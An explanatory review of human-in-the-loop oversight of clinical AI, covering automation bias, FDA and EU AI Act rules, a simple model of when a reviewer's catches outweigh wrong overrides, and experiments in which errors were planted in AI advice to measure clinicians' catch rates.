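# Human review of clinical AI: why it may fail and what could replace it

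## What it means to keep a clinician in the loop

Human review of clinical AI is the practice of having a doctor, nurse or other health professional check what an AI system produces before it affects a patient. Hospitals and regulators commonly accept such systems on the condition that this check takes place. The arrangement is called "human in the loop" or, in medicine, also "clinician in the loop". It assumes that the software will sometimes be wrong and that a trained person who looks at each output will notice the errors.

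A patient with a lingering cough has a chest X-ray. Software analyses the image, draws a box around a small pale spot in the right lung and labels it suspicious for cancer. The spot may be a tumour or an old scar, and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images, must decide whether to accept the flag. If the radiologist accepts it, the patient has a CT scan and perhaps a biopsy. Otherwise the patient goes home. The software may also miss a tumour, and then the radiologist has to find it unprompted.

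Two rates measure how well the radiologist does this job. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrong-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong answer. A radiologist who rejected every flag would correct every false alarm, but would also send home every patient whose tumour the software had flagged.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinical work as shifting from making decisions to reviewing them, with the clinician as the "final filter". The agency adds that this arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

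### What the reviewer sees

How hard the check is depends on what the software shows the clinician. With an image reader, like the one in the example, the radiologist has the same picture as the software and can look at the spot.

Clinicians have less to look at when they review a risk score. Software that estimates a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, turns vital signs, laboratory results and medical history into a number or an alert. The clinician can inspect those inputs and examine the patient, but cannot directly check whether the prediction is right because the sepsis has not happened yet.

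Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce text, have two main uses in the clinic. As assistants, they answer a clinician's questions, for instance with a list of possible diagnoses and the reasons for each. As note writers, they turn a recorded consultation or a patient's file into a draft note, discharge summary or message. Their characteristic fault is hallucination, which is content that the model has made up or that its sources do not support, such as an examination finding that nobody recorded. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* that AI-written discharge documents can be readable and coherent yet contain hallucinations, omissions and clinically relevant inaccuracies. A reviewer can catch an invented finding by checking it against the source, but an omission is harder to spot because nothing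 in the draft shows that something is missing.

The same researchers analysed public Reddit discussions among nurses, doctors and health informatics staff. In four threads about AI documentation, contributors said that drafting was faster but that they still checked and corrected the drafts. A few described rebuilding clinical reasoning that the draft had left out. Four threads of pseudonymous posts cannot show how common this is, but they do show that checking a draft involves repeating part of the work of writing the note.

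Agents are AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent might read a referral letter, retrieve earlier test results, draft an order for a scan and prepare a message to the patient. The clinician may see only the finished order and a button to approve it, or a step-by-step log that is too long to read. If the agent retrieved another patient's results, the order may still look sensible and give little hint of the mistake.

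### In the loop, on the loop and in command

In the usual medical sense, a human is in the loop when they must review or approve each AI output before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when they monitor the AI as it acts and can step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates the second arrangement with software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. The software handles most reports alone and passes a case to a person when, for example, it is unclear whether the event was serious.

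Kandikatla and Radeljić also describe a human in command, a term they take from European Union guidelines of 2019, meaning that people keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. A hospital board is in command if it decides whether to buy the X-ray software, which patients to use it for, and when to switch it off, even if no board member ever looks at an X-ray. The categories can overlap. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, and that researcher would fit the definition of a human in the loop equally well.

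In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop more widely, as anyone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. This includes some people whom others would place "on the loop". The definition deliberately doesn't require the person to be effective, so someone who rubber-stamps every output still counts, because the law regularly puts people in that position without ensuring that they can do what lawmakers want of them. The scholars also warn that focusing on the person at the final step leads people to overlook everyone else who shapes the result, such as the engineers who select the training data.

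### The jobs a reviewer may have

The job of the person in the loop often goes unstated. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles and argue that nobody can tell whether adding a human has worked unless lawmakers choose among them. Four jobs matter most for a clinician.

The most obvious purpose of keeping a clinician in the loop is to correct errors. An example from outside medicine gives some idea of the stakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MIDAS to identify fraud and, if the accused person did not respond, to begin seizing tax refunds and wages, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these automated determinations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the effect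 of review, but the reviewers evidently missed many errors.

A clinician may also adapt sound advice to a particular patient. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The software has not erred in the ordinary sense, but it lacks this information, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate.

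A clinician can also give patients reasons for a decision. A patient facing a biopsy will want them, and some AI models work in ways that even their designers cannot explain. But a clinician who does not understand how the software reached its conclusion can offer only a rationalisation after the fact.

The clinician may also be there to bear responsibility. That is fair if the clinician has the information, time and power to make the decision. Otherwise, the clinician becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. The incentive this gives developers depends on liability law. The remaining roles on the list include taking over when a system breaks down, slowing it down, respecting the dignity of the person affected by the decision, and preserving human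 jobs.

One person can do some of these jobs while failing at others. A radiologist who accepted every flag would correct nothing, but could still explain the finding to the patient and take responsibility for it afterwards. Poor error correction would therefore not make clinicians dispensable, but it would undercut the claim that their review makes the AI safe. The evidence below mainly tests error correction, which is also the job researchers can measure most easily, by comparing a reviewer's answers with the correct ones.

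### Why a reviewer may miss an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. A radiologist who accepts a false flag on a scar makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a tumour because it wasn't flagged makes an error of omission.

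According to AHRQ, time pressure and heavy workload make the bias worse. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, but checking every output thoroughly uses up some of the time the software saves, so clinicians who want to keep that time have a reason to check less.

A related problem, vigilance decline, grows as the software improves. People who monitor a highly reliable system become less watchful and may miss its few errors. If image-reading software is wrong once in 200 images, a radiologist who reviews 50 a day will encounter an error about once every four days and will spend the rest of the time confirming correct readings.

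A person who reviews AI is thus doing a different task from a person who works alone, and the combination of human and AI has weaknesses of its own. Policymakers overlook this when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, as though the strengths of the two would simply add up. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

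### What the rules require

Regulators can check a product before it goes on sale, and hospitals can check it before they use it. But according to *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026), much of the governance of medical AI still falls to the individual clinician in the room, and clinicians are poorly prepared for it. The main official texts differ in how much they do to prepare them.

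The World Health Organization's position is the broadest. Atiku and colleagues report it as the principle that humans should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. Under this principle, humans make the final decision, which counts as a form of control, but what a clinician needs to make that decision well is left unspecified.

In the United States, the possibility of review helps to determine whether the FDA regulates a piece of software at all. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. In 2016 Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding reading of that exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

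- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

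The X-ray software fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how carefully the radiologist checks it. The independent-review criterion therefore matters mainly for tools that work from records and text, including many risk scores and LLM assistants. To help developers meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that they state the software's purpose and the patients it is for, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and show the clinician relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data.

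The agency also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, it would not regulate a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the 2022 version placed this limit under a different criterion, and that the FDA has still not settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

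The FDA assumes that a clinician who has enough time and the right information will exercise independent judgement. Its recommendations concern what the developer discloses, though it adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to see whether their design meets the criterion. Crootof and colleagues observe that the statute's test depends on what the developer intends and doesn't require a clinician to review anything. They also see an incentive to add a human reviewer in name only, since exemption saves a developer time and money. When Duke University built its sepsis alert system, Sepsis Watch, the team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that it qualified as decision support rather than a diagnostic device.

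The European Union's AI Act addresses the reviewer more directly. It places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duty of human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The form of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the article does not require a clinician to approve each output, and human-on-the-loop arrangements are possible. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, with some exceptions.

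Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that Article 26 gives hospitals a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This describes what a reviewer needs more fully than the WHO's principle or the FDA's criterion does, but it still assumes that a reviewer who has all this will catch the errors. Article 14 relies on reviewers' awareness of automation bias to counter it, and experiments can test whether that awareness does much to weaken the bias.

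None of these EU duties applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that counts as high-risk under EU product-safety law. The later date covers AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Atiku and colleagues explain that producing clinical text does not in itself make a system high-risk, so a note-writing tool that is not a medical device can fall outside Article 14 even though its drafts may contain hallucinations.

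## Theory: when a second check helps and when it harms

A clinician who reviews an AI's answers can correct wrong ones but can also replace right ones with wrong ones. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, three numbers determine whether review improves accuracy: the AI's error rate (p), the reviewer's catch rate (c) and the reviewer's wrong-override rate (w).

### The accuracy condition

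The AI gets a share p of all cases wrong and the reviewer corrects a share c of those, so review gains p × c. The AI gets the other 1 − p right and the reviewer spoils a share w of those, so review loses (1 − p) × w. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w

In a yes-or-no decision, overturning a wrong answer always gives the right one, but with ten possible diagnoses, a reviewer who overturns a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

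Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers. Over 1,000 cases, the result depends on how good the AI is:

| AI error rate | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoilt | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 70% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 2% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 98% | 93.9% |

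The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. This reviewer breaks even at an AI error rate of w / (c + w), or about 11%. Someone who caught every error but wrongly overrode 5% of correct answers would lower the accuracy of any AI that erred in fewer than about 4.8% of cases.

Psychologists model this kind of checking with signal detection theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people who check AI work. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. It equals Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(w), where c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer overrides, w is the share of right answers they override, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The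 criterion is how suspicious the reviewer must be before overriding an answer. A test that counts only caught errors gives higher scores to reviewers who override more readily, even if they are no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

The reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 1.4 and could do better by changing the criterion. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to override only when the evidence is at least (1 − p) / p times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. That ratio is nine at an error rate of 10%. Under the standard model of two normal curves with equal width, the reviewer would then correct about 19 errors instead of 40 but spoil only 10 correct answers, raising accuracy to 90.9%. At an error rate of 2%, even the best rule gains only roughly one correct answer in 8,000 cases.

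A reviewer with any ability to spot errors can avoid doing harm by overriding rarely enough for the particular AI. Clinicians do change how often they override. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the blood clots in the lung that an AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the rejected findings were wrong.

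### What changes as the AI improves

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) take this reasoning furthest in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms clinicians alone, having a human correct its errors will probably make the results worse. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

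Their conclusion does not follow from the arithmetic alone. An AI can be more accurate than a clinician overall and still be wrong in cases that the clinician gets right, and a reviewer who overrode it only in those cases would be more accurate than either alone. The essay's conclusion therefore also depends on clinicians being unable to identify those cases, which experiments have to test. Sumant Ranji, a physician, also objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that many of the studies behind such comparisons score separate tasks, often with simulated patients, and that doing better on a measurable task does not always mean better care.

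If anything, the table overstates the benefit of reviewing a very accurate AI, because it holds the catch rate at 40% even though vigilance declines when errors are rare. According to *The message matters*, a study of computer aids for visual search, radiologists miss an estimated 20–40% of cancers at initial breast screening, partly because cancer is rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the same finding to AI errors and argues that verifying highly accurate output can cost more than verifying less accurate output. If rarity cut the catch rate from 40% to 20%, the reviewer would break even at an AI error rate of 20% instead of 11%.

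Economists reach a similar result by looking at effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which a more accurate AI gives people less reason to think for themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains a related problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call the "human-AI contracting paradox". When the AI is nearly always right, an employer who pays for accurate results can hardly tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, so the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises steeply as the AI becomes more reliable.

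One way around the problem is to review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a fact-checking task outside medicine. Across all cases, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human raters, by majority vote, 80.6%. People then reviewed only the cases in which the AI had low confidence. On those, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, and overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Reviewers who were less accurate than the AI overall still produced a small gain.

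### When errors differ in severity

Accuracy counts every mistake alike, and patients do not experience them alike. Let A be the average harm that a corrected error would have done and B the average harm of a spoilt answer. Review then reduces harm if

p × c × A > (1 − p) × w × B

At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer in the table corrects 40 errors and introduces 45, so review is worthwhile if the corrected errors are at least 13% more harmful than the introduced ones. At an error rate of 2%, they would have to be about six times as harmful.

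The benefit of a second check depends on which AI outputs are reviewed. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to AI performance measures for radiologists, describes a tool that detects 94% of lung clots and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. In a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, the tool is right on 95% of scans, yet 63% of its flags are false alarms. Only about 0.2% of the scans it does not flag contain a clot.

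If the same reviewer checks 1,000 of these scans, reviewing the flagged ones removes about 19 false alarms but dismisses one or two real clots. Reviewing the unflagged ones finds less than one missed clot on average and adds about 46 false alarms. A false alarm may lead to another scan or needless blood thinners, while a missed clot can kill. Reviewing flagged scans is worthwhile only if a missed clot is less than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, and reviewing unflagged scans only if it is more than about 64 times as harmful. No single ratio of harms makes both worthwhile, unless the reviewer becomes more reluctant to dismiss a flag than to add one.

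A clinician's interests may conflict with the patient's. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could expose the patient to unnecessary treatment. Overriding it means documenting and defending the decision not to take a biopsy, and facing liability if the AI is right. A clinician who considered only the extra work and liability would accept too many flags.

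### When the clinician and the AI err on the same cases

A second reader helps only where the first is wrong and the second is right. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) imagine a hospital where clinicians and an LLM separately diagnose the same 1,000 cases. The clinicians alone are wrong in 80 cases, the LLM alone in 60, and both in 15. The clinicians' error rate is thus 9.5% and the LLM's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% × 7.5% of 1,000), so the 15 shared errors are 2.1 times the expected number.

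A clinician who always kept their own answer would correct 60 of the model's 75 errors, a catch rate of 80%, but would also replace 80 correct answers with wrong ones, leaving the hospital with 20 more errors than if it used the model alone. To do better than the model, the clinician has to know in which of the 140 disagreements to keep their own answer. Perfect judgement in those cases would raise accuracy to 98.5%, leaving only the 15 errors that the clinician and the model share.

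A human reviewer and an AI are likely to make some of the same errors because they tend to find the same cases hard. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. They also cite evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are difficult for AI. Outside medicine, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and LLMs tend to make the same forecasting errors, and that prompting the models to reason differently did not reliably change this.

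In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that, on 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed more from LLMs' errors than one LLM's errors differed from another's. A clinician may therefore be a better second reader for an LLM than a second LLM, even if the clinician's errors are not fully independent of the LLM's.

Those comparisons measure people and machines working separately. Once clinicians see the AI's answer, their errors may start to resemble its errors. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that radiologists with AI advice made less use of the patient's clinical history, which the AI often lacks. Some reduction is rational when the AI makes the image more informative, but the observed reduction was about 2.6 times the rational amount. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal,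 Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what the radiologists already knew.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject a model if shared errors exceed, say, 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm. But proving independence takes a lot of data. A pair with independent errors would pass their test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000.

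### Two standards of success

The accuracy condition compares the reviewed AI with the AI alone. A hospital may care more about how the reviewed AI compares with its clinicians before it adopted the AI. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose that oversight may count as successful if the clinician and AI together either beat the AI alone or do at least as well as the unaided clinician.

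A pair can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose the reviewer in the table would be right 80% of the time without AI. With the AI that errs in 10% of cases, the pair is right 89.5% of the time, better than the reviewer alone but worse than the AI alone. With the AI that errs in 30% of cases, the pair is right 78.5% of the time, better than the AI alone but worse than the reviewer alone. Schlicker and colleagues observed both patterns in their experiment with physicians and heart sounds.

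Each standard answers a different policy question. If a regulator permits an AI because clinicians are expected to correct it, the pair has to outperform the AI alone, since otherwise the clinicians' changes have not helped on balance. If a hospital is deciding whether to introduce the AI, the pair must at least match its unaided staff. Neither standard requires the pair to outperform both the AI alone and the clinicians alone, a result that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call "synergy" and treat as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Medical informatics long assumed synergy. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites the field's "fundamental theorem", that a human and a computer together outperform either alone, and points to medical reasoning tasks in which AI alone does better.

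### Ineffective or unavailable: Price's argument

Price argues that, in the conditions in which clinicians work, the clinician who is supposed to oversee the AI is often ineffective, absent, or both. Price concludes that safe medical AI cannot depend on individual clinicians, and wants developers to test it on the assumption that no expert will review its output.

Time is the most straightforward premise. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price says that double-checking takes time that many clinicians do not have. Price's *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (2024) adds that designers and regulators tend to imagine a "time-rich expert". The FDA's refusal to exempt software for time-critical decisions only partly addresses this, because clinicians are rushed when they make other decisions too. A hospital could pay for more time, but the clinics with the heaviest workloads are often the least able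 to do so, and vigilance costs more as the AI improves.

Training is the premise most open to change. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports that Price accepts that clinicians' general knowledge of AI will improve as medical schools teach it. But general knowledge does not reveal the faults of a particular tool. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it and failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Even a well-trained doctor has little chance of noticing this when seeing one X-ray at a time, but someone comparing results across hospitals could.

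Algorithm aversion is a good objection to Price's premise about attention, which rests on automation bias. Emanuel and colleagues, who also doubt the value of review, point to this opposite tendency, in which people override advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it. So deference can't fully explain how people respond to advice, but distrust is also a problem for review because it raises the wrong-override rate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on spotting lies, people advised by a model that was 90% accurate scored only 76%.

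A separate problem, which even perfect reviewers would not solve, is that some clinics have no specialist to review the AI's results. AI could widen access most where specialists are scarcest. Price gives the example of a tool that does part of an ophthalmologist's job. If an ophthalmologist must confirm each result, a clinic without one gains nothing. A specialist elsewhere could review the images remotely, perhaps only those the AI is unsure about. Each specialist could then serve more patients, though somebody must still employ them.

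Compulsory review is a burden where specialists are scarce, but the shortage is not evidence that the AI is safe without review. The pneumonia algorithm is a reason for caution, because a small rural clinic may differ most from the hospital where developers trained the software and may also have the fewest people to notice when it fails. A fair test would compare the AI with the care the clinic's patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or no examination at all.

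### The cost of verification

Even for a clinician with time to spare, a proper check may take as much work as the AI saved. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the verification of an LLM's answer into three steps. If a model recommends a drug and cites three trials, the physician must first check that the trials exist and contain what the model attributes to them. The second step is to check that the model has interpreted them correctly, since they may, for instance, have excluded patients with kidney disease. The third is to check that the recommendation follows from all three trials together and suits this patient. By then the physician has read the evidence, weighed it and reached a conclusion, which is the work the model was meant to save. The model's explanation is of limited help because it is also generated by the model and may not reflect how the model arrived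 at the answer.

But checking is often quicker than doing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines an analyst who gets an AI draft of a financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The analyst checks the figures against company filings, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. In medicine, a radiologist can look at a marked spot far faster than a physician can reconstruct an argument from several trials. Ashoo's objection is therefore strongest for answers that combine evidence, and weakest where the clinician can see the source at a glance. Even when it saves no time, an LLM may be worth consulting if it suggests a diagnosis the physician had overlooked.

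Lijo also calculates when checking saves time. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix later. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes. Dividing the five minutes by this saving gives a threshold error rate of about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is lower, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves. The model assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct draft, which favors checking.

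The same model shows why reports of time saved can be misleading. If an AI errs in more than 8.5% of drafts and a worker believes it errs only a tenth as often as it does, the worker saves about 12 minutes a task by checking less. But everyone together loses 33.5 minutes a task once the later damage is included. A hospital that measured only the time spent on each note would prefer this worker to a careful one.

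### Rare disasters and careless deployment

Average accuracy can hide a rare fatal error, which may be the best reason to keep reviewing an AI that is nearly always right. In Lijo's model, giving an escaped error ten times the weight lowers the AI error rate above which checking is worthwhile from 0.85% to about 0.08%. A hospital would need to audit about 3,600 drafts in a row without finding a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the AI is below the lower threshold and that it could safely stop checking.

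Even when an error would be catastrophic, review helps only if the reviewer catches it. Suppose that an AI makes one catastrophic error in 10,000 cases and no others. The reviewer in the table has a 40% chance of catching it and will wrongly override about 500 correct answers, so the catastrophe would have to be about 1,250 times as bad as a wrongful override to justify the review. Review would make more sense if the reviewer intervened only against an obvious danger. If this reduced wrongful overrides from 5% of correct answers to 0.1%, the ratio would fall to about 25. That could work for a tenfold overdose, which a pharmacist might spot immediately, but a forgotten allergy looks like any other omission. Clinicians also do not necessarily look harder when more is at stake. Ashoo cites a study in which junior clinicians in simulated consultations were no better at detecting hallucinations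 when the clinical stakes were higher.

Review might also do some good even when it catches no errors. If doctors must sign for every output, they have a reason to refuse bad software, and developers and hospitals have a reason not to offer it. This effect depends on who is held responsible for mistakes. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The US Federation of State Medical Boards, in a 2024 policy that Ashoo quotes, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Holding doctors responsible does little to restrain a hospital that chose the software, unless the doctors are free to refuse it.

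Bastani and Cachon find that a firm may delay adopting an AI because keeping its reviewers vigilant costs too much. That cost is highest for the most reliable systems, so it would delay their adoption more than that of less reliable ones.

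## Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice

Hospitals seldom know their clinicians' catch rate, because nobody has marked in advance which of the AI's outputs are wrong, and an error that the reviewer misses usually leaves no record. To measure it, researchers take cases whose correct answer is established, make some of the AI's recommendations wrong, and give the cases to clinicians who do not know which ones were changed. The catch rate is the share of these planted errors that the clinicians correct. The same experiment can measure the wrong-override rate, although published accounts often leave it out.

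### Wrong advice compared with right advice, or with none

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose clinicians diagnose 60% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. An experiment that compares wrong advice with correct advice finds a loss of 30 percentage points. Only five of those points are harm from the wrong advice, because clinicians on their own would have scored 60%. The other 25 are the benefit they would have gained from correct advice.

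In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Drops in accuracy this large are hard to explain without automation bias, but we can't tell from them how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion.

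*Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* describes an experiment in which 45 trainee and expert ophthalmologists judged 120 photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They worked first alone and then, at least a week later, with an AI whose judgements the researchers had made wrong in 30% of cases. With AI, the ophthalmologists were right 63.9% of the time when it was right and 47.9% when it was wrong. They had been right 48.4% of the time without AI, so wrong advice seems to have left them about as accurate as before, and the 16-point gap seems to come mostly from right advice helping them. However, the unaided figure covers all 120 photographs, so its closeness to 47.9% could be a coincidence if the altered cases were unusually easy or hard.

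*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations significantly lowered accuracy from baseline.

### An AI that fails step by step

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues includes an unaided baseline and also tests whether doctors notice that a system has broken down. Forty-eight participants listened through headphones to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the last. In the last block they also showed the picture of one recording while playing another, as a further clue that the system had broken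 down.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half worked under cognitive forcing, which meant they had to classify the sound before they saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. Their first answers also show how well they did without the AI's help.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The unaided answers, which were given first, did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings or tired listeners are unlikely to explain the fall. This was true even in the last block, where the picture and the sound did not match, which suggests that the mismatch was not enough by itself to lower accuracy. The researchers caution, however, that they cannot fully separate its effect from that of the failing advice.

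In the last block the AI was wrong about every recording, so the participants' accuracy is also their catch rate. Their rate of 58.3% is only 8.3 percentage points above the 50% expected from tossing a coin, although it looks respectable beside the results of other experiments.

The first block allows a rough estimate of the wrong-override rate. The AI was right about nine recordings out of ten, and the participants were right about 81.5% of them. The participants must have rejected nearly 10% of the AI's correct recommendations if none of them caught its single error, and about 21% if all of them did. Review therefore lowered accuracy when the AI was fairly good, but raised it when the AI was very bad. From the second block on, the participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working alone.

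Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52.1% of the time, against 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. Some participants in the first group switched to the AI's answer in that block, and every switch replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These results don't establish that forcing does harm, because the groups had 24 members each and individual scores varied widely. The 12.5-point difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for a single comparison.

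Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own answers dropped, even though their unaided accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. By the end, confidence had fallen by about as much, but it fell sooner.

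The paper calls its participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Few were cardiologists, and one in six had used digital heart recordings before. Results did not vary with experience, but a moderate advantage could easily go undetected with so few experienced doctors. The AI's accuracy also fell faster and further than it does in most real failures. A drop from 90% to zero in 40 cases should be easier to notice than a slow loss of a few points, though participants saw only ten cases at each level.

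In practice, a doctor may also be able to check the AI's advice against the patient's progress. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and later judged the drug more effective for them. The physicians' attitude to AI and their view of the system's reliability made no difference. If a wrong label shapes the treatment, the results may appear to confirm the label.

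### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

Unlike a yes-or-no judgment about a heart sound, a chatbot's diagnosis comes with reasons that a physician can check against the facts of the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tests whether physicians do this. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, and NEJM AI published it in April 2026.

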